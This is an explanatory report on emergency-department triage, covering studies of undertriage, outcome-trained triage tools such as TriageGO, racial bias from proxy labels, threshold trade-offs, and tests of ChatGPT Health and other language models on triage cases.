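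Some of the worst mistakes may not count as undertriage. The Kaiser rules are based only on what happened in the department, so if a doctor mistakes a dissection for a pulled muscle and sends the patient home, where he dies, the patient's level 3 can count as correct. Sax and colleagues excluded people who left before seeing a clinician, some of whom may have left because of a long wait. The study of three emergencies also omits anyone who died before doctors could make the diagnosis.

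Other evidence suggests greater harm. Berkowitz and colleagues found that undertriaged children had 3.74 times the odds of a return visit within 14 days requiring admission or emergency treatment, compared with matched children at level 3. The children were matched on treatment, admission and arrival time, but differences in illness could still explain part of this gap.

Woodworth and Holmes (2020), in *JUST A MINUTE*, avoided much of this problem by using the near-random assignment of patients to triage nurses. Some nurses' patients wait longer than others', and since patients do not choose their nurse, the difference should have little to do with how sick they are. For patients who arrived in a serious condition, an extra 10 minutes' wait raised the hospital's cost of care by an average of 6%. At that rate, an 8-minute delay would add about 5%. The effect faded to zero for less serious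 cases. Higher costs suggest that patients got worse while they waited, but they are an indirect measure of health. The method also assumes that the nurse affects the cost only through the wait, which is doubtful if the triage level also influences what the doctor orders.

A recent Canadian case shows what a rare failure can look like. Prashanth Sreekumar went to an Edmonton emergency department with chest pain in December 2025 and died while waiting for care (CTV News, *Fatality inquiry into death of man in Edmonton ER*, 2026). A surgeon thought he had needed immediate intervention, according to Mulcahy's report from the inquiry (*Man that died in Edmonton ER room needed immediate intervention*, 2026). His death does not prove that his triage level was wrong, since a patient with the right level can also die waiting in a full department. Alberta responded with a programme in which physicians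 help to triage patients (Global News, *Alberta’s hospital triage program now in operation*, 2026).

Noovo Info's *Un coroner demande un réexamen après un décès survenu aux urgences* (2026) reports that a 61-year-old woman in Quebec died after nearly three hours in an emergency waiting room, and that a coroner has asked the health authority to re-examine her care. Global News' *Quebec coroner recommends review after woman dies following ER wait* (2026) reports that staff had judged her less urgent after a normal first ECG, although her chest pain persisted. An ECG can be normal at first and change later, and it cannot rule out every dangerous cause of chest pain. A normal result is therefore a poor reason to lower the priority of a patient who is still in pain, unless staff repeat the test or examine the patient again.

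Undertriage seems to delay care by only minutes for most patients in departments where staff reassess them. The Kaiser data cannot rule out serious harm to a small number of patients. That harm is most plausible in conditions such as dissection, where a delay is dangerous and no routine test catches the mistake.

### Automated ranking when nobody looks again

The 8-minute delay from a wrong label occurred in a department full of nurses and doctors who could see the patients. The Kaiser team's planned AI tool would keep that protection, because it would use a patient's medical record to help nurses choose a level. But suppose a clinic uses a model to rank messages from patients, and staff read only those at the top. A man who writes that he feels tired and has an aching jaw may be having a heart attack. If the model gives his message a low score, nobody will see him sweating in a waiting room,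 and his treatment may be delayed by far more than 8 minutes.

The clinic should therefore not copy an emergency department's threshold for action. If a miss does nine times as much harm as a false alarm when staff usually catch it later, the formula gives a threshold of 10%. If nobody catches it and the harm rises to 99 times that of a false alarm, the threshold falls to 1%.

A ranker also needs to reassess cases, because a label that was correct on arrival can become wrong. Dodge and Patel discuss a 2026 study of early deterioration among emergency patients waiting for a hospital bed. They caution that patients aren't necessarily stable once a doctor decides to admit them, and they recommend structured reassessment, especially at shift changes. For the clinic, this would mean asking the man after an hour whether his symptoms had changed and scoring his reply. Running the same model again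 on his original message would probably repeat the mistake.

The clinic's equivalent of the ECG protocol would be a rule that a nurse phones anyone who mentions chest, jaw or arm pain, whatever score the model gives. This rule would cover only the dangers its designers had thought of. Staff could look for others by reading a random sample of low-ranked messages. If 1% of those messages were urgent, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one.

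Without such a sample, the clinic might never learn of its misses. The Kaiser rules can identify undertriage because staff eventually treat most of the patients whose level was too low. If the clinic checked its ranker the same way, by looking for urgent care after a low score, it would count every unopened message as correctly ranked.

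## A triage model trained on outcomes instead of nurses' scores

Developers train a triage model on past visits and must choose what it should predict about each one. It can predict the level the nurse assigned, which teaches it to triage as nurses do, or what happened afterwards, such as death, intensive care or admission to hospital. Many of these outcomes depend on decisions by doctors and insurers, who also make mistakes, so a model trained on outcomes instead of nurses' scores may still learn from human error.

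Many tests of AI triage still use nurses' levels as the correct answers. *Emergency Department Packed to the Gills?* (Berthold, 2024) describes one at the University of California, San Francisco. Researchers had a model extract symptoms from the notes of 251,000 adult visits to judge who needed treatment first, then compared its judgements with the ESI levels. Such a test marks a model wrong when it correctly disagrees with a nurse. The Kaiser nurses gave level 1 or 2 to only 65.9% of patients who had a critical intervention, so a model that recognised all of these patients would be marked wrong on about a third of them. A model trained on nurses' levels would also learn any ethnic disparities in them.

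Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, trained its model on more than a million past visits to predict admission instead. *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that researchers compared the model with more than 500 nurses on nearly 50,000 visits, and that adding the nurses' predictions did not significantly improve its accuracy. Predicting admission helps a hospital prepare beds, but it does not measure urgency. A patient with an infected leg may need a week of antibiotics in hospital but be able to wait an hour for a doctor, while one with a severe allergic reaction needs an injection within minutes and may go home the same evening.

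### How TriageGO turns predictions into levels

TriageGO is a commercial triage tool that predicts several outcomes. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed it, and their emergency department replaced the ESI with it in 2017, according to *Data Driven Approach Yields New Approach for Emergency Department Triage*, an ACEP Now article by one of the developers (Hinson, 2023).

According to *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026), the tool separately estimates each patient's probability of critical care (intensive care or death in hospital), emergency surgery and admission. It uses the patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, active medical problems and means of arrival. If the probability of critical care or surgery passes a set threshold, the tool recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise, it recommends level 3, 4 or 5 based on the probability of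 admission.

The five levels therefore still combine two quantities, as in the ESI, but the lower levels depend on the likelihood of admission instead of the number of resources. Under the ESI, a healthy teenager who needs stitches and an X-ray is level 3, because those are two types of resource. TriageGO would probably recommend level 4 or 5, because the teenager is very unlikely to be admitted.

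The recommendation appears on the nurse's screen within seconds, with a short explanation based on Shapley values, which measure how much each input raised or lowered the prediction. The nurse might read that a patient's age and low oxygen raised the predicted risk. Nurses can follow the recommendation or choose another triage level.

Training on outcomes also lets the tool estimate risk as a probability, which ESI levels don't provide. A hospital can compare a 4% risk of critical care directly with the threshold F / (F + M), but it can't do the same with a level 3, which has no fixed probability.

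### Results at three emergency departments

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care* (Taylor, Chmura and colleagues, 2025) compared about 175,000 visits to three emergency departments of one American health system in the 180 days before and after each department adopted TriageGO. The share of critical-care patients whom nurses identified at triage rose from 78.8% to 83.1%, so the share they missed fell by about a fifth. The time from arrival to entering a care area fell from 12 to 8 minutes.

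Nurses also used the levels differently. The shares below come from counts that Levin and colleagues report:

| Level | Before TriageGO | After TriageGO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| 4 or 5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |

The gain in sensitivity is more convincing because nurses gave urgent levels to fewer patients, as the top row shows, so they didn't catch more critical patients simply by rating more people as urgent. If "identified" means level 1 or 2, as in most studies of triage, the levels separated critical patients from the rest better than before.

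The study cannot show how much of this was due to the tool, because staffing, training or the mix of patients may also have changed between the "before" and "after" periods. The departments adopted TriageGO between 19 May 2021 and 4 April 2023. If the first and last of them started on those dates, their "before" periods covered the winter and their "after" periods the summer, when fewer people have serious respiratory infections. The first "before" period also fell during the COVID-19 pandemic. Levin and colleagues adjusted for recorded differences, which reduced the estimated fall in median length of stay from 19 minutes to 15.6, but they acknowledge that unmeasured differences may remain.

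The reference standard may have shifted too. If a doctor is more willing to send a borderline patient to intensive care because the screen shows level 2, the admission will then make level 2 count as correct. The faster move to a care area does not have this problem, but it does not show that fewer patients died or were harmed.

Several of the researchers have a financial interest in the result. Johns Hopkins has licensed the technology to Radiometer, a subsidiary of the Danaher Corporation. The university is entitled to royalties, as are Scott Levin and Jeremiah Hinson, who work for another Danaher subsidiary. Andrew Taylor, the lead author of the 2025 study, reports research funding from a third subsidiary. *Enhancing Emergency Department Triage Equity With Artificial Intelligence* (Hinson, Levin and colleagues, 2025) lists three of its seven authors as affiliated with that third subsidiary.

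Danaher also funded the 2026 analysis, which estimates what the tool is worth to a hospital. If the tool speeds up a crowded department by 5%, the hospital could pay up to $66.02 per visit and still break even under one accounting method, but only $4.69 under another. Levin and colleagues recommend that hospitals use the first method, arguing that most of an emergency department's costs are fixed. Both figures hold only if the tool caused the gain in speed.

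Random assignment would deal with the problem of other changes, but it does not guarantee a believable result. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* randomly assigned 18,000 adults to the ESI, the Manchester system or a different AI-supported system. The odds of dying in the department were 61% lower with the AI-supported system than with the Manchester system (odds ratio 0.39, 95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.47). With 6,000 patients in each group, an interval this narrow implies that roughly 6% of the Manchester group died in the department. The figure was 0.14% at the Dutch hospital that used the ESI. According to its abstract, the study could not firmly establish cause and effect.

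### Outcomes that are also decisions

Unlike death, admission to hospital or intensive care depends on a doctor's decision. *Machine Learning–Based Prediction of Clinical Outcomes for Children During Emergency Department Triage* acknowledges that the criteria vary between hospitals, but responds that its models did better than conventional triage across a wide range of thresholds. Those thresholds set how high a predicted risk must be before someone acts on it. Changing them does not change which children a hospital sent to intensive care, so it does not test the label.

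TriageGO's developers train a separate model for each hospital, which makes the predictions fit local practice. It also makes a patient's triage level depend partly on local custom. If one hospital admits nearly everyone with chest pain and another sends most of these patients home after two blood tests, the same man could be level 3 at the first and level 4 at the second.

The triage level can also influence these decisions. It affects when patients are seen, in what kind of room, and whether by a doctor or a nurse practitioner, according to AHRQ's *Machine Learning to Improve Patient Triage in the Emergency Department*, a page from the US government's healthcare research agency. Suppose doctors admit 30% of patients with a certain condition who are assigned level 2 and 20% of those assigned level 3. If nurses assign level 2 to half of the White patients and a quarter of the equally ill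 Black patients, and level 3 to the rest, doctors will admit 25% of the White patients and 22.5% of the Black patients. A model trained to predict admission will still learn this gap, though it is much smaller than the one a model would learn by copying the nurses.

Outcome labels can also overstate a group's severity. If slow treatment sends more Black patients to intensive care, a model trained on that outcome will predict a higher risk for similar patients, which partly compensates for the nurses' bias. The outcomes alone do not show whether the labels understate or overstate severity.

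Successful treatment can also make an emergency look less dangerous in the model's training data, as it can in studies that check nurses' levels against outcomes. If epinephrine stops a woman's severe allergic reaction and she goes home, she counts as low-risk on all three of TriageGO's outcomes, although the ESI handbook puts her at level 1. The effect is greatest for the emergencies a department treats best. The model may still rate such a patient as urgent because of abnormal vital signs, and the nurse can override it, but a system without a nurse would need a separate rule for such conditions.

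Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, provide some evidence on admission as a label. They used 376,211 visits to the Boston hospital in MIMIC-IV, where doctors admitted 43.4% of White patients, 28.6% of Black patients and 25.0% of Hispanic patients. They trained one model on age, sex, vital signs, complaint, means of arrival and triage level, and another on the same data plus race. Adding race raised the predicted probability of admission by an average of 1.9 percentage points for White patients and lowered it by 3.1 points for Black patients and 5.0 points for Hispanic patients. (The paper's abstract gives different figures, which come from data that the researchers rebalanced so that each group was the same size.)

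So at this hospital, Black and Hispanic patients were less likely to be admitted than White patients with similar recorded details. Doctors may have admitted them less readily, or the White patients may have had more illnesses that the data left out. The area under the curve was almost the same for both models (0.838 without race and 0.839 with it), so a check of overall accuracy would not reveal the shift. Licoppe and colleagues describe the effects as large, but they divide the average change by a standard deviation. That standard deviation must be only about two to four percentage points for these three groups, so their measure is better evidence of a consistent shift than of a big one.

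TriageGO leaves out race and ethnicity so that it does not learn biased patterns. In the article by Brooks, Hinson says this may not be enough, because one group's lists of medical problems may be less complete than another's. His team therefore checks whether the predictions are equally accurate for each group, and it found equal accuracy in its own hospitals. But the check compares predictions with recorded outcomes, so if doctors admit one group too rarely, a model that predicts too few admissions for that group will still pass.

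### Spending as a stand-in for need

An algorithm that many American health systems used shows how a biased label can pass such a check. It was meant to find patients with complex health needs for programmes that offer extra nurses and appointments. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. For its programme, the hospital automatically selected patients whose scores were in the top 3% and asked primary care doctors to consider the others above the 55th percentile.

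At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, 26.3% more than the White patients' average of 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

The algorithm did not use race. Its developers had trained it to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year, and it did so about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting transport or time off work, lower trust in the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients. An accurate forecast of spending therefore understated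 how ill Black patients were.

The researchers estimated the effect on selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This probably overstates what a better algorithm could achieve, because the exercise used patients' actual illnesses, which a real algorithm would have to predict, and never brought in sick White patients from below the cut-off.

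A more practical test was to train three new models on the same kind of data with different labels. The table describes the patients whom each model put in its top 3%:

| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
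| Number of active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group. The group also accounted for less of the spending, which matters if the purpose is to save money. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting cost was reasonable for that purpose, but note that these programmes mainly prevent sudden deterioration and do not reduce costs overall.

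When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758, with the other inputs and the training method unchanged.

Doctors' judgement corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made the figure 18.3%, and choosing those with the most predicted illnesses at each score would have made it 26.9%. A human check on a biased ranking may therefore reduce bias much less than training the model on a better label.

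Counting illnesses also has a weakness, because the count includes only illnesses that a doctor has diagnosed. *Potential source of bias in AI models* notes that the chance of finding an abnormality depends on how often someone tests for it, and that developers often treat a missing test as a normal result. In Obermeyer and colleagues' data, Black patients had fewer outpatient visits than White patients (4.31 a year against 4.94) despite being sicker. Some of their illnesses may have gone unrecorded, in which case even the improved label understates their need.

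### One model judged by nurses and by outcomes

Testing a model against several labels makes it less likely that one label's faults will decide the result. In *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, Hang Sheung Wong and Tsz Kwan Wong tested a language model on 236 visits to a Hong Kong hospital in 2023. Before choosing one of five triage levels, the model looked up relevant sections of the local triage guidelines and similar cases among 3,000 past visits, a method called retrieval-augmented generation.

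Retrieval raised the share of cases in which the model chose the same level as the consensus of senior nurses from 54.2% to 80.2%, and raised weighted kappa from 0.80 to 0.90. The two senior nurses who first rated the cases had a weighted kappa of 0.89 with each other. Comparing 0.90 with 0.89 slightly favors the model, because a consensus removes some of the individual mistakes that lower agreement between two people. The past cases also carried the levels that ordinary triage nurses had assigned, so part of the improvement may have come from copying local habits.

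The researchers then classified the outcomes of the 226 patients for whom they had enough information. Thirteen were severe (for example, emergency surgery or death), 117 were intermediate (treatment such as intravenous drugs, or admission) and 96 were mild. They combined the triage errors into a harm index. A severe patient placed in one of the two lowest levels counts 5, an intermediate patient placed there counts 2, and a mild patient placed in one of the top three levels counts 1. Patients at the lowest levels typically waited about 240 minutes at this hospital, compared with about 32 minutes at level 3.

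| Who triaged | Severe patients placed too low | Intermediate patients placed too low | Mild patients placed too high | Harm per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 0 | 13 | 18 | 19.5 |
| Model without retrieval | 0 | 8 | 30 | 20.3 |
| Model with retrieval | 0 | 6 | 19 | 13.7 |

The weight of 5 had no effect, since neither the nurses nor the models placed a severe patient too low. The nurses score better than the model without retrieval only if the weight set at 2 stays below 2.4. The model with retrieval beats the nurses at any value of that weight above about 0.14, so its lead doesn't depend on the exact choice.

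Chance is a bigger concern than the weights. The model with retrieval did less harm than the nurses in 14 cases and more in 8, a difference that could easily be random (P = 0.29). It placed significantly fewer intermediate patients too low, but that result is based on only seven people. The researchers describe both nurse consensus and outcomes as proxies for true severity, and treat the study as a reason to test the model on live patients. The underlying language model, DeepSeek-V3, is well behind the best models of late 2026.

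### How a threshold trades one error for another

Even with a good label, someone has to decide how high the risk must be before acting. In *Evaluating performance and potential clinical benefit*, Bakidou, Caragounis and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 47,357 injured adults in Sweden and tested it on 29,709 in Norway. The model estimates whether a patient is severely injured, to help ambulance crews decide whether to drive to a trauma centre. The label is a score that hospital staff calculate from the patient's injuries, so it depends less on treatment decisions than admission does.

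In this study, undertriage means that a severely injured patient went to a hospital that is not a trauma centre, and overtriage means that a less injured patient went to one. The researchers tried two thresholds. They chose one to produce 5% undertriage and the other to produce 35% overtriage, in line with American recommendations. The paper's figures give approximately these numbers of patients:

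| | Undertriage | Overtriage |
|---|---|---|
| What actually happened | 4,200 (56.0%) | 6,788 (30.6%) |
| Model with the higher threshold | 1,256 (16.8%) | 7,769 (35.0%) |
| Model with the lower threshold | 374 (5.0%) | 13,549 (61.0%) |

The researchers set the lower threshold so that undertriage would fall from 56% to 5%. They found that overtriage would then double, from 30.6% to 61%.

Lowering the threshold adds more overtriage for each case of undertriage it avoids. Compared with what actually happened, the higher threshold avoids 2,944 cases of undertriage and adds 981 of overtriage, or one for every three avoided. Moving to the lower threshold avoids another 882 cases of undertriage but adds 5,780 of overtriage, or about 6.6 for each one avoided. That is worthwhile only if taking a severely injured patient to the wrong hospital is more than about 6.6 times as bad as taking a less injured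 patient to a trauma centre.

The model's advantage over current practice is probably smaller than the table suggests. Norway has only four trauma centres, and crews may take a severely injured patient to a nearer hospital because of distance, mountains or local policy. The study counts each of these journeys as an error, but assumes that every patient the model labels as severe would reach a trauma centre. When the researchers instead defined undertriage as a severely injured patient arriving with no trauma team to meet them, and used a slightly different injury score, the current rate was 15.5%.

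Bakidou and colleagues also report that combining the model with current practice would reduce undertriage to 2.7% and overtriage to 19.7%. They calculated this by taking the errors made in practice and removing the cases the model got right. But when a crew and the model disagree, the crew does not know which is right, so it needs a rule for deciding. If either judgement is enough to send a patient to a trauma centre, the same figures imply 2.7% undertriage but about 72% overtriage. If both must agree, overtriage is 19.7% but undertriage is about 58%.

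The estimate that the model could save up to 223 lives depends on the same calculation. To reach the patients the crews missed, Norway would have to follow the first rule, which would send about 9,200 more people without severe injuries to its four trauma centres. The estimate assumes that care there would stay as good.

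## A health chatbot tested on 60 written cases

Someone who types symptoms into a chatbot at home has no nurse or ambulance crew to overrule its advice. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Within weeks, OpenAI reported about 40 million daily users, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing it two days after the launch and found that it undertriaged 52% of emergencies (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). That figure, which drew wide attention, rests on only four of the study's 60 cases, and other models' results on those four depend heavily on how they are required to answer.

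### Errors at both ends of the scale

The researchers wrote 30 scenarios from 21 fields of medicine, each in two versions. One version gives only symptoms and medical history, and the other adds measurements such as vital signs or blood tests. Three physicians chose the correct advice on a four-level scale. They accepted only one level for half of the 60 cases, and either of two neighbouring levels for the other half.

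Each case then had 16 variants, which differed in the patient's race and sex, in whether the patient faced an obstacle such as lack of insurance, and in whether the patient mentioned a remark such as a friend saying it was nothing serious. This gave 960 answers. The prompt told ChatGPT Health to rely only on the message, to choose one letter from A to D, and to choose even if it would normally ask questions first. For the cases with a single correct level, the results were:

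| Correct advice | Cases | Answers | Correct | Undertriage | Overtriage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% | (not possible) | 64.8% |
| B: see a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| C: see a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| D: go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | (not possible) |

A tool that tends to choose the middle of a scale produces this pattern. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that extreme cases may be rare in the model's training data. The overtriage was mild, since ChatGPT Health sent none of the patients who could stay at home to an emergency department.

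Measurements helped most with minor illness. ChatGPT Health told a man with a sore throat to see a doctor in 13 of the 16 variants that gave only his symptoms, but in none of those that also gave a negative strep test and a normal white cell count. Measurements did not help with emergencies, where undertriage was 56% with them and 47% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

Race and sex had no significant effect, though the study could not rule out an important one. Remarks from other people did have an effect. In cases with two acceptable levels, the recommendation shifted in 3.3% of answers without a remark and 13.3% with one. The published odds ratio is 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), which can make this ten-point rise sound larger than it is. The odds ratio calculated directly from the counts is about 4.5. The higher figure comes from a statistical model that compares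 variants of the same case, and such models give larger odds ratios when some cases shift much more easily than others.

The result also does not show that a dismissive friend makes ChatGPT Health miss emergencies. Some remarks raised a false alarm instead of playing the symptoms down, and only 21 of the 40 shifts were towards less urgent care. Of the 32 shifts that followed a remark, 30 stayed within the range the physicians accepted. In cases with one correct level, undertriage was slightly lower with a remark (13.4%) than without (17.9%), though this difference, too, may be due to chance.

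A more serious failure involved suicidal patients. ChatGPT Health can display a banner that links to a crisis line. The researchers tested seven scenarios with suicidal patients in two versions each, and in ten of these 14 cases the banner did not appear in any variant. For one patient who had thought of a specific method, it appeared in all 16 variants without blood tests and in none of the 16 that included normal results. The results had no bearing on the danger, but including them stopped the system from acting.

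### Two diagnoses behind the 52%

The four emergency cases are two scenarios, each in two versions. In one, a 36-year-old with asthma has been wheezing for 12 hours and has used a rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief. In the other, a 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes has early diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by lack of insulin. ChatGPT Health gave level C instead of D in 33 of 64 answers, 28 of them about asthma. In its explanations, it often identified the warning sign, a raised carbon dioxide level, and then noted that the patient could still speak in full sentences.

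In the peer review file for Ramaswamy and colleagues' paper, a reviewer pointed out that 16 variants of one case are not 16 independent tests, and that the variations barely affected most answers. At the reviewers' prompting, the researchers also tested stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, and ChatGPT Health chose the emergency department in all 128 answers. Pooling all six scenarios gives 33 misses in 192 answers, or 17%. Neither this figure nor the 52% from the original two scenarios is the true rate, because nobody chose the scenarios to match the emergencies that users describe. Mount Sinai, where most of the researchers work, announced that the tool had undertriaged more than half of the cases needing emergency care. The announcement mentions the tool's success with textbook emergencies but not that the rate comes from two diagnoses.

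The correct level for the asthma patient is also in dispute. Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay either patient's care. Their three physicians agreed closely (kappa 0.90), but all three co-wrote the paper and worked from guidelines that one of them compiled. A physician on a later replication did not think the asthma patient clearly needed an emergency department. If level C were acceptable for asthma, ChatGPT Health's undertriage rate on the four cases would fall from 52% to 8%.

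### The same four cases in other formats

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) reported that replication in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They gave the 60 cases to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using only the reference variant of each case, in which the patient is a white man with no remark from anyone else and no obstacle to care. They tried four prompts: the original, the original without the instructions on how to answer, a rewrite in the style of a patient's message, and that rewrite with an instruction to reply with one letter.

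When a model answered in prose, two other language models, acting as judges, converted the answer into a letter. In the table, a range means that the judges disagreed:

| Answers below level D | ChatGPT Health, 16 variants | Six models, original prompt | Original wording, free text | Patient's wording, free text | Patient's wording, one letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, with measurements | 13 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 0–1 of 6 | 4–5 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
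| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 | 8 of 12 | 5 of 6 | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, with measurements | 5 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 1–5 of 6 | 6–9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Undertriage rate | 51.6% | 16.7% | 35.4% | 50.0% | 20.8% |

Across all 60 cases, accuracy varied little by format, from 79% to 84%. On the four emergencies, the undertriage rate ranged from 17% to 50%.

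Free text scored worst partly because the scale has no level for "today". A typical answer about ketoacidosis without measurements told the patient to check their glucose and ketones now, be seen the same day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not check. The judges had instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore any conditions attached. They rounded "today" down to level C, which allows a wait of up to 48 hours, and every answer they scored as a miss was a C.

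The scoring was also unreliable. The two judges read the same six answers on ketoacidosis in the original wording, but one counted five misses and the other counted one.

Many free-text answers were also incomplete by design. By a keyword count, 60% gave advice that depended on something the patient still had to check or report, and 37% asked a direct question. In real use the patient could reply, but the test scored the first message as if it were the final advice.

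Waiting for a reply is safe only if enough patients reply. Suppose a patient has a 30% chance of needing emergency care, and a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. Sending every such patient to the emergency department causes an average of 0.7 false alarms per patient. Asking first does almost no harm if the patient answers promptly, but if a share r of patients never reply and stay at home, the average harm per patient is equivalent to r × 0.3 × 9, or 2.7r, false alarms. Asking is better only if r is below about 26%. A test with a single message cannot measure r, so it cannot show whether a conditional answer is safe.

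The format can also have the opposite effect. In an earlier experiment, Fraile Navarro and colleagues wrote their own asthma case and asked five models about it 25 times in each format. In free text, all five recommended emergency care every time. When they had to choose a letter, two Claude models still recommended it every time, but GPT-5.2 did so 4 times, Gemini 3 Flash 6 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. So no fixed correction can convert a rate measured with letters into a rate for ordinary conversation. Because the models answered again in each format, the researchers also could not fully separate changes in the advice from changes in how it was scored.

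### Failures that the replication does not explain

Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health because it was unavailable in their region. The version in the original study ran on a small model, GPT-5 mini. In the asthma case with measurements, ChatGPT Health undertriaged 13 of 16 variants, while the six other models made no mistakes in 12 attempts with the same prompt, which points to a weakness in the product rather than the format.

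For a like-for-like comparison, the replication uses ChatGPT Health's answers to the four reference variants, and one of those answers (25%) rated the urgency too low. This comparison makes the product look better than it should. Ramaswamy and colleagues' supplement shows that ChatGPT Health undertriaged the asthma patient without measurements in 15 of 16 variants, and its one correct answer was for the reference variant. Almost any other variant of that case would have given a higher undertriage rate in the comparison.

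Using one variant also leaves out the remarks from friends and relatives. In a smaller experiment, Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran all 16 variants of each of the two symptoms-only emergencies on two models. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. Claude Opus 4.6 recommended it in 13 of the 16 variants without a remark but only 3 of the 16 with one. Such remarks may therefore affect some models even in clear emergencies, although the original study found no such effect in ChatGPT Health.

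The replication did not test the crisis banner either. Pulse, a British publication for health professionals, reports that OpenAI responded to the original study by saying that the study did not reflect typical use and that the model is continuously updated. The format experiments support the point about typical use, but the banner should not disappear in any format when a patient adds normal blood results.

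### Models that fix on the first complaint

More information from the patient helps only if the model uses it. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do, using conversations between a triage nurse and a patient, most of them generated from records of real visits. Six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, estimated the ESI level after the first four turns, which cover the main complaint, and again at four later points.

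The models had a weighted kappa of 0.59 to 0.70 with the recorded level when given the complete written record. In the conversations, agreement was lower at every point and did not reliably improve as the patient said more. Deleting the later turns barely changed agreement, while deleting the main complaint changed it by 0.02 to 0.21. When the researchers moved the complaint to the end, agreement returned to its usual level once the model reached the complaint. The models therefore seem to rely more on what the complaint is than on whether it comes first.

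The models detected the later evidence. Without seeing the opening turns, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 both identified an average of 3.8 warning signs per conversation for patients at level 1 and 1.8 for those at level 5. But in the four models whose probabilities the researchers could inspect, the probability of the correct level fell as the conversation went on. Its geometric mean dropped to between about a half and a sixth of the starting value.

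In another test, the models could wait for more information before choosing a level, but they usually chose sooner than three clinicians did. On 50 conversations, the clinicians' weighted kappa with the recorded level was 0.89 to 0.94, and the best model's was 0.295. The clinicians' agreement is higher than nurses usually achieve with live patients, so the generated conversations were probably clearer than real ones. That should have made the task easier for the models too, which makes their low scores more concerning, but the gap may be a different size in a real department. The models agreed with one another more than with the recorded levels, so a majority vote among them would probably repeat the same mistakes.

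### Later tests and newer models

*CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) dealt with two of the problems in the earlier scoring. Asking for information can count as correct, and same-day care counts as urgent. Eleven models answered in free text as patients revealed their symptoms in stages.

Even with a short instruction to be safe and practical, the models missed between 9.8% and 56.9% of the 51 urgent situations. GPT-5.5 missed the fewest, but it recommended urgent care in 16.5% of the situations that were not urgent. It also recommended seeing a professional in 56.9% of those where the patient needed only a question or self-care advice. Rounding "today" down therefore does not fully explain undertriage in free text.

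When the right step was to ask for information, only 33.5% of the models' answers in Hua and colleagues' study did so. Fraile Navarro and colleagues counted many questions and conditions, but the two studies may differ because they classify answers differently. Fraile Navarro and colleagues count an answer that combines advice, warning signs and questions as conditional, while Hua and colleagues may classify it as premature advice. Hua and colleagues argue that such a mixture makes it hard for a sick person to see what to do next.

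Newer models may do better on respiratory emergencies. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports undertriage in 4 of 50 responses to high-risk breathing problems from ChatGPT-5.5 (8%), 8 of 50 from Gemini 3.5 Flash (16%) and 11 of 50 from Grok 4.1 (22%). The cases and scoring differ from those in the ChatGPT Health test, so these results do not measure how much ChatGPT Health has improved.

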